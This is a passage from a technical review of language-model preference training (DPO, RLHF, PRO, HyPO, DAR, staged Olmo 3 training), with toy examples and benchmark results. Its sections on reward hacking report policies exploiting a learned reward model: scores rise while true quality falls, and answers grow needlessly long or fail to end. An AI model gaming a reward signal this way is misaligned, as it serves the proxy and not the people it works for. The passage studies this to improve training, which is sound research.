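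Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features matter in a fine-tuned reward model. For a model with 4,096 features, k log d would then be between 35% and 62% of d, so the advantage would be at most a factor of two or three if the unknown constants were equal. The theorem also fixes the second token's weights in advance and does not extend directly to longer responses.

To test the theory, Shi and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large on a safety dataset and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when it used the true reward and the policy was weak, but online DPO won when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also weak. When the policy and reward model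 were both strong, RLHF's lead grew as they scaled up the rewards, because online DPO's loss follows the penalised objective less closely when reward gaps are large.

These results match the theory, but in the strong-reward runs RLHF used the true reward, which no developer has. In a second experiment, closer to practice, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 labels. The reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as labels became scarcer. These reward models had an ordinary linear output with no restriction on the number of features, so the advantage of learning a reward separately may extend beyond the cases the theorem covers, or may have another cause.

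They also think DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because the reward model was weak, since it started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the result was known.

### How DPO can lower the average reward

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a small case in which DPO makes a policy worse even with unlimited, unbiased labels. A prompt has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the start θ is 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1.

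The parameter θ can raise the probability of y₁ relative to y₃ only by lowering that of y₂ relative to y₃ by the same factor. The implicit reward gap is βθ between y₁ and y₃, −βθ between y₂ and y₃, and 2βθ between y₁ and y₂. The true rewards rank both y₁ and y₂ above y₃, but no value of θ produces that ranking. The model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

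DPO then has to weigh the errors on different pairs against each other, and the weights are the numbers of comparisons. Write a for βθ and n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ for the counts. Training stops when

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(-1)-\sigma(2a)\big]+n_{13}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(a)\big]-n_{23}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-a)\big]=0$$

Each bracket is the true chance that one response beats another minus the chance the policy implies. If most comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, the middle term dominates. Annotators prefer y₁ in 73.1% of those comparisons, so DPO raises θ, which makes the best response, y₂, less likely.

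The table shows the results at β = 1. The uneven counts are 5 comparisons of y₁ with y₂, 5 of y₂ with y₃, and 50 of y₁ with y₃. The labels in each group follow the Bradley-Terry proportions exactly.

| Training | θ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, uneven counts | 0.401 | 0.472 | 0.212 | 0.316 | 0.896 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.426 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.167 |
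| RLHF with the true reward | −0.995 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.418 |

More labels in the same proportions would not help, because multiplying all three counts by the same number leaves the equation unchanged. Changing β would not help either, because it rescales θ without changing its sign. Poor coverage is not the cause, since the starting policy produces each response a third of the time.

RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate. The starting policy is in the class and has no divergence penalty, so the policy that maximises the penalised objective must have an average reward of at least 1. Even with equal counts, DPO achieves only about 40% of RLHF's improvement.

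Explicit scores would not solve the problem when the data are fixed and the policy class is inadequate, even though they are much more informative than preferences. Difference matching, which fits the implicit gaps to the true reward gaps by squared error, gives θ = 0.4 with the same uneven counts, almost the same as DPO. The leave-one-out version on fresh responses would reach −0.995, because its loss then follows the gradient of the penalised objective.

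A designer who adds a reward term to DPO should expect the same sensitivity. If a dataset contains many comparisons on one topic and few on another, the policy may sacrifice accuracy on the rare ones to fit the common ones. It is less clear how often this happens in large language models, which usually have far more parameters than there are labelled pairs and so can often fit nearly every pair in the training data. The problem is more likely when a developer trains only a small set of added parameters.

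### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number, δ, which can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{y}\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\Big\|^2$$

The sum in the penalty runs over all 2n responses. Without the penalty, δ could fit every label by itself and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty restricts δ to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. When β is large and the policy stays close to its starting point, a reward function affects the RLHF solution only through the average of the reward times ∇log π_ref. If the average of δ times ∇log π_ref is zero, adding δ to the reward does not change the solution.

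In the example, ∇log π_ref is 1 for y₁, −1 for y₂ and 0 for y₃, so the restriction is δ₁ = δ₂. The gap of −1 between y₁ and y₂ must come entirely from the policy, which gives 2βθ = −1. At β = 1, AuxDPO ends at θ = −0.5 with an average reward of 1.199, whatever the counts. This is better than DPO under either set of counts but well short of RLHF, because the approximation is poor when the policy moves that far. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.05 and RLHF gives θ = −0.053.

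The method is harder to justify for full fine-tuning. With more trainable parameters than responses, the gradients are usually linearly independent, so only δ = 0 satisfies the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to one batch at a time and stop δ from shrinking to zero. The theorem does not cover this version, because a non-zero δ usually does not satisfy the restriction exactly.

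AuxDPO nevertheless did well in the paper's tests. One test measured how often three trained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gave a chosen response a higher probability than a rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons. Another test had Llama 3.1 8B answer MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
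|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro's own training questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO answered fewer questions correctly than the starting model in several subjects, including biology, history and law. AuxDPO improved on the starting model in all ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list. They also report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter, which fits the idea that it compensates for an inadequate policy class. But they ran no RLHF on these models, so the experiments don't show that AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution. The extra numbers may help for another reason, such as reducing the influence of labels that are hard to fit.

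### Must the RLHF policy favour the chosen response?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a different condition, which concerns the reference policy instead of the model class. It states that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF solution makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one in every pair. From the exact solution,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

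The condition requires the left-hand side to be positive. It fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward gap to offset.

A single pair of responses is enough to test the claim. Let the reference log-ratio be −3, so the reference policy is about 20 times more likely to write the worse response than the better one, and let the reward gap be 1. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry proportions, with some favoring each response, DPO's loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 1, as in the toy case. The policy's log-ratio is then −3 + 1/β, the same as in RLHF.

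| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proposed condition hold? | No | Yes |
| RLHF log-ratio | −2 | 1 |
| DPO log-ratio, labels in both orders | −2 | 1 |
| DPO log-ratio, only labels for the better response | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At β = 1 the condition fails, but DPO and RLHF still agree, and both leave the worse response about 7.4 times as likely as the better one. At β = 0.25 both make the better response 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. Whether the two methods agree depends on the labels, not on the sign of the log-ratio.

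The paper's proof reaches a different conclusion because its two halves use different data. The half showing that the condition is sufficient uses labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The half showing that it is necessary starts from the RLHF solution, makes the chosen response slightly more likely, and shows that DPO's loss falls, but it counts only labels that favor the chosen response. In the example, raising the implicit gap from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.313 to 0.287 but raises the average loss over all labels from 0.5822 to 0.5832. With one-sided labels, the loss would fall even when the condition holds, so the same argument would prove that DPO and RLHF never agree.

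The paper's appendix concedes that DPO's algebra works whatever the sign of the log-ratio, and that RLHF also favours the rejected response when the condition fails. In that case, the penalised objective itself may not give developers what they want. Developers who expect training to make the better response more likely than the worse one need a smaller β, a better reference policy or a different objective, because switching from DPO to RLHF with the same penalty would not help.

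The case appears to be common. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and β = 0.1, the paper finds that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs. The reference log-ratio has a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward gap divided by β averages only 0.20. Two features of the measurement make the 45.5% hard to interpret:

- The log-ratio adds up over all the tokens in a response, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. Much of the spread may reflect length.
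- An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means a reward gap of 0.02, which would imply that people choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. The scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, and on a larger scale fewer pairs would fail.

Long responses also make the weakening of DPO's updates a more serious problem. For a pair that starts one standard deviation below zero, DPO's weight at β = 0.1 drops to about 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Training may therefore end with the rejected response still more likely, even if one-sided labels would eventually push the log-ratio towards infinity.

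The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher log-ratio. The resulting loss is DPO's with a positive margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\gamma\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big]\Big)$$

The paper proves that a large enough γ makes every chosen response more likely than its rejected counterpart. The proof assumes the chosen response always has the higher true reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model it often does not, and if a dataset contains both orders of the same pair, no policy can satisfy both. The margin is also enormous for real text. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so its reciprocal is about 10³⁰. Either the experiments used a normalised probability, or the margin gave every pair the maximum weight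 of 1.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the method won 32.6% of comparisons, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. In a further test, the reference policy was deliberately damaged by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. Each method was then applied to the rest. The figures for this test are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

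| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs failing the condition | DPO | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

This is good evidence that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor, but it does not show that DPO reaches a different solution from RLHF. The paper did not run RLHF from the same damaged references, and RLHF's penalty would also have kept the model close to them.

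### What pairs leave undetermined

When large models are trained on relatively few pairs, many different policies can fit the labels equally well, which is the opposite problem from misspecification. DPO's loss doesn't change if both log-probabilities in a pair rise or fall by the same amount. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

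Suppose two responses each start with a log-probability of −100, and β is 0.1. Training lowers the chosen response to −120 and the rejected one to −150. The implicit reward gap is now 3, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049, a large improvement. But the chosen response is now about 485 million times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to text that nobody evaluated.

Guo and colleagues locate the cause by splitting the DPO loss into two parts with the same combined gradient. For a single prompt, let μ be the distribution from which the responses come:

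$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big]\;+\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)\big)\Big]$$

The score s(y) is the average chance that response y beats another response, minus one half. The first part raises the probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The second part uses no labels. It treats every pair as a tie and pulls the two responses' implicit rewards together, which keeps the policy near its reference.

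If μ covers every possible response, the second part is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy, so it controls absolute probabilities as well as relative ones. Ordinary DPO computes this part only on the labelled pairs, without comparing them with other responses, so the labelled responses can all become less likely together without increasing it. The first part doesn't prevent this either, because the scores average to zero and a shift common to all the labelled responses cancels.

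Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) restores the missing comparisons. It cannot compute them for every possible response, so it groups all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. For pairwise data, PRO amounts to DPO with added ties between each labelled response and the group. A setting η between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the labelled responses get.

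In the earlier example, A, B and C have equal reference probabilities and β = 1. Annotators prefer A to B in 73.1% of comparisons, and nobody has evaluated C.

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one solution | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| DPO, another solution | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 |
| PRO, η = 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.259 | 0.327 |

Both DPO solutions have the lowest possible loss because A is e times as likely as B in each. PRO has one solution, which keeps C close to its reference probability. The added ties also shrink the implicit gap between A and B from 1 to 0.47, so PRO does not recover the RLHF solution at this setting. The gap approaches 1 as η approaches 1.

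PRO protects less in real text than in this example. The unlabelled responses together have a probability of almost exactly 1, both before and after training. The comparison with the group therefore usefully pulls each labelled response back towards its reference probability, but it places almost no limit on a particular unlabelled response, which can gain probability from the others without changing their total. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PRO cannot distinguish between responses inside the group, but argue that this matters little because most of them start with extremely low probabilities.

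They trained Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and tracked its answers to test prompts. With DPO, the answers grew sharply longer and their win rate against the dataset's chosen responses fell substantially, while with PRO, length and win rate stayed near their first measured values. Although KTO scores responses one at a time, its average length still rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.6%. This agrees with the long answers that Badrinath and colleagues got from KTO on a model of the same size.

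Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and chose the best β for each method. The pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, compared with 19.2 for DPO. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, it scored 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO. Without the length adjustment, DPO was slightly ahead, at 19.8% to 19.6%.

A practitioner would not notice underdetermination from the training loss or the implicit reward gap, because both can improve while it gets worse. They would need to plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses as separate curves. A steady fall in the chosen curve is a warning but not proof of a fault. In the original toy case, the exact solution lowers B's probability from 0.333 to 0.212, even though B wins half of its comparisons with C. The warning is more serious if answers to held-out prompts also keep getting longer and win fewer comparisons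 against the chosen responses, as happened with DPO on Pythia.

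## Choosing which responses to train on

Under DPO, unlabelled responses can gain probability, and PRO only loosely limits this. Another remedy is to judge the responses the model writes as it learns. Developers can train on a fixed set of responses, as UPO does, or on new ones at every step, as PPO does. They can also work in rounds, training on one batch and then generating the next with the updated model.

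In the earlier case, the labels compare only A and B, and one of DPO's solutions gives C a probability of 0.9. Nothing in the fixed data corrects this. If the current model wrote the responses, nine in ten would be C, and a judge would soon mark C down. *The Importance of Online Data* proves more generally that offline methods like DPO are guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only if the data cover, roughly speaking, everything that any policy might write. For on-policy reinforcement learning, partial coverage is enough.

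Fresh responses can miss excellent answers that the model rarely generates. If such an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, four samples per prompt will include it for about one prompt in 2,500. A fixed dataset can contain that answer because a person or a stronger model wrote it.

### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

Most comparisons of offline and on-policy training change several things at once. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing human annotators with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, and treating its scores as the true standard of quality. Because the model can score any text, they could also use it to measure exactly how well each method met that standard.

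The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers. For another 120,000 prompts, each fine-tuned model wrote several responses, and the judge scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one. The offline methods trained on this fixed set, while the on-policy methods generated four new responses per prompt during training. Some on-policy runs used the judge's own scores, and others used a reward model trained on the preference dataset, which is closer to the situation of a developer who has only human labels.

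The table gives win rates over the fine-tuned starting model, according to the true judge. The first figure in each cell is for 1,024 held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and the second is for 805 prompts from a different source, AlpacaEval. "KL matching" and "squared matching" are the two forms of reward-aware preference optimisation, here with four responses per prompt.

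| Method | Responses | Source of scores or labels | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | True judge | 70.5 / 71.6 | 81.7 / 82.2 |
| SimPO | Fixed | True judge | 71.6 / 72.0 | 79.6 / 77.0 |
| KTO | Fixed | True judge | 65.8 / 62.8 | 68.9 / 68.2 |
| KL matching | Fixed | True judge | 70.2 / 72.3 | 77.1 / 81.0 |
| Squared matching | Fixed | True judge | 60.1 / 63.8 | 76.1 / 73.4 |
| KL matching | Fresh | True judge | 78.6 / 77.9 | 85.7 / 85.5 |
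| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | Fresh | True judge | 77.9 / 74.8 | 78.5 / 76.1 |
| KL matching | Fresh | Learned model | 57.3 / 58.5 | 52.9 / 52.2 |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | Fresh | Learned model | 57.3 / 56.7 | 52.6 / 53.8 |

Comparing runs that use the same loss best isolates the effect of the responses. With the true judge, switching from fixed to fresh responses improved KL matching by 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B on the familiar prompts. Squared matching, which becomes leave-one-out REINFORCE on fresh responses, also improved at both sizes. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference in the offline runs.

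At 70B, offline DPO nevertheless beat leave-one-out REINFORCE, by 81.7% to 78.5%. This gap alone is weak evidence, because each 70B figure comes from a single run and sampling error on 1,024 prompts is about 2.5 points either way. The two models' average rewards were also almost equal, at 5.805 and 5.796. Cost limited the on-policy runs to at most 250 steps, or 13% of the prompts, and several REINFORCE runs crashed. KL matching never crashed and beat DPO under the same limit, so instability accounts for part of REINFORCE's weakness here.

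The offline condition was also favourable because its responses came from the starting model itself, whereas UPO's dataset contains responses by people and other models. A developer using responses from other sources may lose more by staying offline than these figures indicate.

### Reward hacking

Using fresh responses went from an advantage to a large disadvantage when the reward model was learned from the preference data. At 8B parameters, on-policy training with this reward model won 57.3% of comparisons, while DPO won 70.5%. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. This is the overoptimisation described earlier, also called reward hacking.

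Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model was trained on no responses like C and assigns it 3. With equal reference probabilities, the best policies for the learned reward are as follows.

| Policy | Probability of C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Trained, β = 10 | 0.391 | 1.49 | 0.32 |
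| Trained, β = 1 | 0.844 | 2.65 | 0.11 |

A stronger penalty limits the damage but also limits how much the model can improve where the scores are right. Fresh responses do not help unless someone checks them against the true preferences, because the learned model gives C a high score every time.

The result may even overstate how well the learned model performs, because Sun and colleagues chose checkpoints by the true judge's scores on validation prompts, which a developer without further access to annotators could not do. But they also trained their reward models in a simple way and left better methods to later work. They recommend repeated on-policy training for developers who have a strong reward model or a program that can verify answers. For developers with enough human annotators, they recommend offline rounds with new labels each time, as Meta did for Llama 3.

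An auxiliary reward does not have to be learned from the preference pairs, so newly sampled responses are more useful for the designer's goal than for users' preferences, at least if the program that scores them measures the goal well. A toxicity classifier misses some toxic text too, and a model can lower the reading grade of its responses by writing shorter sentences without explaining anything more simply.

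### Training in rounds

Training in rounds recovers much of the benefit of fresh responses. At the start of each round, Sun and colleagues made the latest policy the reference policy. In the offline version, that policy then generated a new batch of responses, which the true judge scored before training resumed. The table shows results for KL matching at 70B, with familiar prompts first and AlpacaEval prompts second.

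| Round | New batch each round | Fresh responses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 / 79.3 | 85.7 / 85.5 |
| 2 | 85.2 / 88.1 | 88.3 / 88.0 |
| 3 | 90.3 / 92.2 | 90.1 / 93.8 |

On-policy training starts well ahead of offline DPO, but by the third round the two are level on familiar prompts and 1.6 points apart on AlpacaEval. At 8B, three rounds of offline DPO reached 83.0% and 84.5%, compared with 78.6% and 77.9% for the single on-policy run. The later rounds also used new prompts, so not all of the gain comes from newer responses.

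Some of the effect of running several rounds comes from moving the reference policy. If every round found its exact solution, three rounds at a given β would end at the same policy as one round at β/3. In the toy case with β = 1, A's probability would rise from 0.576 after one round to 0.909 after three. Sun and colleagues argue that rounds are safer than a small β because developers can check each new reference policy before building on it. Offline rounds also generate all their responses in parallel, and using only a few rounds gives the policy fewer chances to exploit the judge.

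Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied the range between these schedules. They generated responses with a copy of the model and varied how often they updated that copy. Updating it at every step gives online DPO, never updating it gives offline DPO, and anything in between is semi-online. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simplified relative of PPO that scores each response by its reward minus the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt.

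All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One set trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. The other trained on ordinary chat requests, and an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. The first column below gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems. The other columns give results on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge.

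| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

How recent the responses were mattered much more than whether training used DPO or GRPO. On mathematics, updating the generator only every 100 steps still gave a score of 58.9%. Chat needed more frequent updates. Updating every 100 steps made training unstable, and updating every 10 steps gave a clearly lower Arena-Hard score than updating every step. GRPO ranked above online DPO on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge, but below it when the judge was another version of GPT-4.

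These chat results also show that a learned reward model can be good enough for on-policy training. However, the reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer during training, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints using a reward adjusted for length.

Two of their smaller experiments tested combined losses. Adding the GRPO loss to a version of DPO that pairs every correct response with every incorrect one made no substantial difference. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses did not help either, which they attribute to the fact that the probabilities of those responses were not falling much without it. A second loss on the same responses and the same reward may add nothing new.

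### Using fixed and fresh responses together

HyPO adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses to a DPO loss on fixed pairs. This penalty can determine which policy is learned when several fit the pairs equally well. When the labels compare only A and B, even a very small penalty selects the best-fitting policy closest to the reference.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
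| DPO, one solution | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0.715 |
| DPO, another solution | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.123 |
| DPO plus a very small KL penalty | 0.469 | 0.173 | 0.358 | 0.072 |

The penalty stops C from becoming the dominant response. It also acts on individual responses, provided the policy generates them often enough to appear in the samples, whereas PRO's comparison treats unlabelled responses as a single group. The penalty provides no information about whether C is good, and a larger penalty would shrink the gap between A and B.

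Fresh responses could also remove one of the main limits on UPO's reward term. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use a similar weighted likelihood on responses from the current policy. Their method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), gives each response the weight

$$w(x,y)=\left(\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{a}\exp\!\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

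Here π₀ is the starting policy, π_t is the current one, and *a* sets how strongly training pulls the model back towards π₀. The exponential has the same form as UPO's weight. UPO's term can only raise the probability of responses in its dataset. With fresh responses, however, the updates from equally weighted responses cancel on average, so a response with a below-average weight loses probability.

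The effect also accumulates over repeated rounds. With UPO's probable settings, the likelihood term alone reduced a 5% share of toxic responses to 3.3%, however long training lasted. If the developer then repeated the procedure on a new dataset written by the trained model, the share would fall to 2.2%, and after ten rounds to about 0.07%. Making the temperature ten times as large would have the same effect, but with repeated rounds the developer can inspect the model after each one.

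The first factor in DAR's weight stops this process from continuing indefinitely. If the advantages stay fixed and training fits each target exactly, the policy settles at π₀ exp(A/(aβ)), the usual penalised solution with a penalty of aβ. With a = 0, no such limit exists. In that case, He et al. saw reward hacking, with needlessly long responses, 8% of which never reached an end marker.

In the main test of DAR, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the feedback for training a seven-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. Averaged over three tasks, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model, against 85.2% for GRPO, 83.6% for online DPO and 75.5% for offline DPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from summarisation (98.3% to 83.0%). On harmlessness they practically tied, at 85.8% and 85.5%. The test suggests that training with a weighted likelihood on fresh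 responses is competitive, but gives little reason to expect a larger gain in safety than GRPO provides.

Neither UPO nor HyPO scores fresh responses against the designer's goal. A natural extension would learn users' preferences from fixed pairs and use a program to score fresh responses for the auxiliary reward. This would need no new human labels, but it would lose UPO's main practical advantage of not having to generate text.

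### Is on-policy training too expensive?

Badrinath and colleagues left on-policy methods out of their experiments because generating the responses would have taken too long. On eight A100 GPUs, they needed at least 40 minutes to generate 512 responses with Llama-13B or a larger model. At that speed, a batch of 32 takes 2.5 minutes, and 15,000 batches take 26 days. Training Llama-13B offline took about one day.

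The arithmetic is right, but the generation time and the number of responses both look too high today. At forty minutes for 512 responses, eight GPUs together produce only one response every 4.7 seconds. In the comparison of PPO with online UNA described earlier, 20,000 PPO steps took about eight hours on eight GPUs, though the models and batches may have been smaller. The estimate assumes 480,000 responses, but Sun and colleagues' 70B on-policy runs used at most 64,000, and KL matching still beat every offline method. Even at the estimate's slow speed, generating 64,000 responses would take about three and a half days.

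The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes unusually full records for Olmo 3, its family of open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that better engineering made reinforcement learning four times as fast. Yet Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that the GPUs updating the model still spent about 75% of their time waiting for new responses. For the 32-billion-parameter version that answers directly, the final training runs after the shared base model took 7,128 GPU-hours, equivalent to 37 days on eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning used about three quarters of the energy.

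Response length greatly affects how much compute training uses. The 32B "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering, generated more than 10,000 tokens per response on average during reinforcement learning. Its separate post-training used 17 times as much energy as the direct version's. Because generation is now faster, the 26-day estimate therefore no longer holds for small models with short answers, but generation still uses most of the compute.

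For their second argument, Badrinath and colleagues compare results at equal cost. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model won 55.1% of comparisons when trained with REBEL, an on-policy method that fits differences in reward, and 42.7% when trained with DPO. Training with REBEL costs more than three times as much, and for roughly the same money a developer could apply DPO to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which won 68.4%.

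This is a good argument for a developer who can choose a larger model and cares mainly about the cost of preference training. But the larger model also needed far more pretraining, and each of its answers costs more to produce. A developer who must fit a model onto a phone cannot choose a larger one. At a fixed size, REBEL should be compared with DPO given the same extra compute, for example DPO run in several rounds. Sun and colleagues' 8B results suggest that several rounds of DPO could be the better offline use of that compute.

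### A direct stage followed by reinforcement learning

Developers can change the source of responses during training. Ai2 trains both Olmo 3 versions with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its previous model family followed the same order, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The DPO stage uses fixed pairs of responses. The reinforcement learning stage uses fresh responses and bases rewards mostly on things that can be checked, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

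In theory, this sequence can reach the joint optimum, whereas UPO's sum of losses cannot. DPO supplies the factor for users' preferences. A second stage supplies the factor for the designer's goal if it uses DPO's policy as its reference and maximises the auxiliary reward with the same penalty. In the toy example with a designer's reward of 2 for C, DPO gives (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). Multiplying C's probability by e² and rescaling then gives the optimum, (0.245, 0.090, 0.665).

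The result depends on the second stage's KL penalty. OLMo 2's 32B model used a coefficient of 0.1, while *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 has no penalty. Without one, nothing in the objective preserves what the model learned from DPO. In the toy example, the model would eventually produce C every time, erasing the users' preference for A. In practice, training stops long before that, and many of the last stage's prompts have checkable answers, for which there may be little conflict with users' tastes.

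Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage and describe the DPO data as preparing the model for reinforcement learning. One likely reason this preparation helps is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. With 16 samples per prompt, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one success in 15% of groups. If an earlier stage raises its success rate to 10%, that rises to 81%. Offline training, which takes less compute than generating fresh responses, can thus make each fresh response more informative.

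The stages can also have different goals. For the direct version of Olmo 3, Ai2 adjusted the lengths of responses in the DPO pairs to encourage concise answers, then used reinforcement learning to improve core skills. Ettinger and colleagues say the model's answers stayed brief. Because Ai2 could build pairs that differed in length, it put the designer's goal of brevity into the pairs, which is the reverse of UPO's division.

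Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved on DPO by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning, across both model sizes. These figures don't isolate the value of running the two methods in sequence, since the last stage adds new prompts, rewards and a great deal of compute. One DPO run for the 32B Think model took at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. Ai2 later extended the reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Nobody in these reports trained a model with a single combined loss on the same data and budget.

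The order of training can also matter a great deal. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on chat, its Math500 score ended at 33.3%, down from 47.4% before either stage. Training on chat first and then on mathematics gave 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat. Mixing both kinds of prompt in the same batches gave a higher Math500 score (57.3%) but a lower AlpacaEval 2 score (65.6%).

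Separate stages let developers tune and inspect one goal at a time, but each stage adds its own settings to tune. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs made up 97% of the compute used for DPO and 91% to 93% of that used for reinforcement learning. A team that has enough compute for only one or two runs may still prefer UPO's single offline pass, even though staged training has better theoretical support and can correct the model's own outputs.

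## Setting the weights and tracing the frontier

Developers must decide how much each goal counts, whether they train with one combined loss or in stages. There is rarely a known correct weighting, so they usually train several models with different weights, measure each one on every goal, and choose among the results.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates. From any point on it, improving one goal makes another worse. When one of the goals is satisfying users' preferences, this is the preference frontier.

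### A frontier with three responses

Suppose the preference reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the designer's score is 1 for C and 0 for A and B. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, β is 0.5, and the weights on the two goals sum to one. Each goal rewards only one response, so a policy's average preference reward is its probability of A, and its average designer's score is its probability of C.

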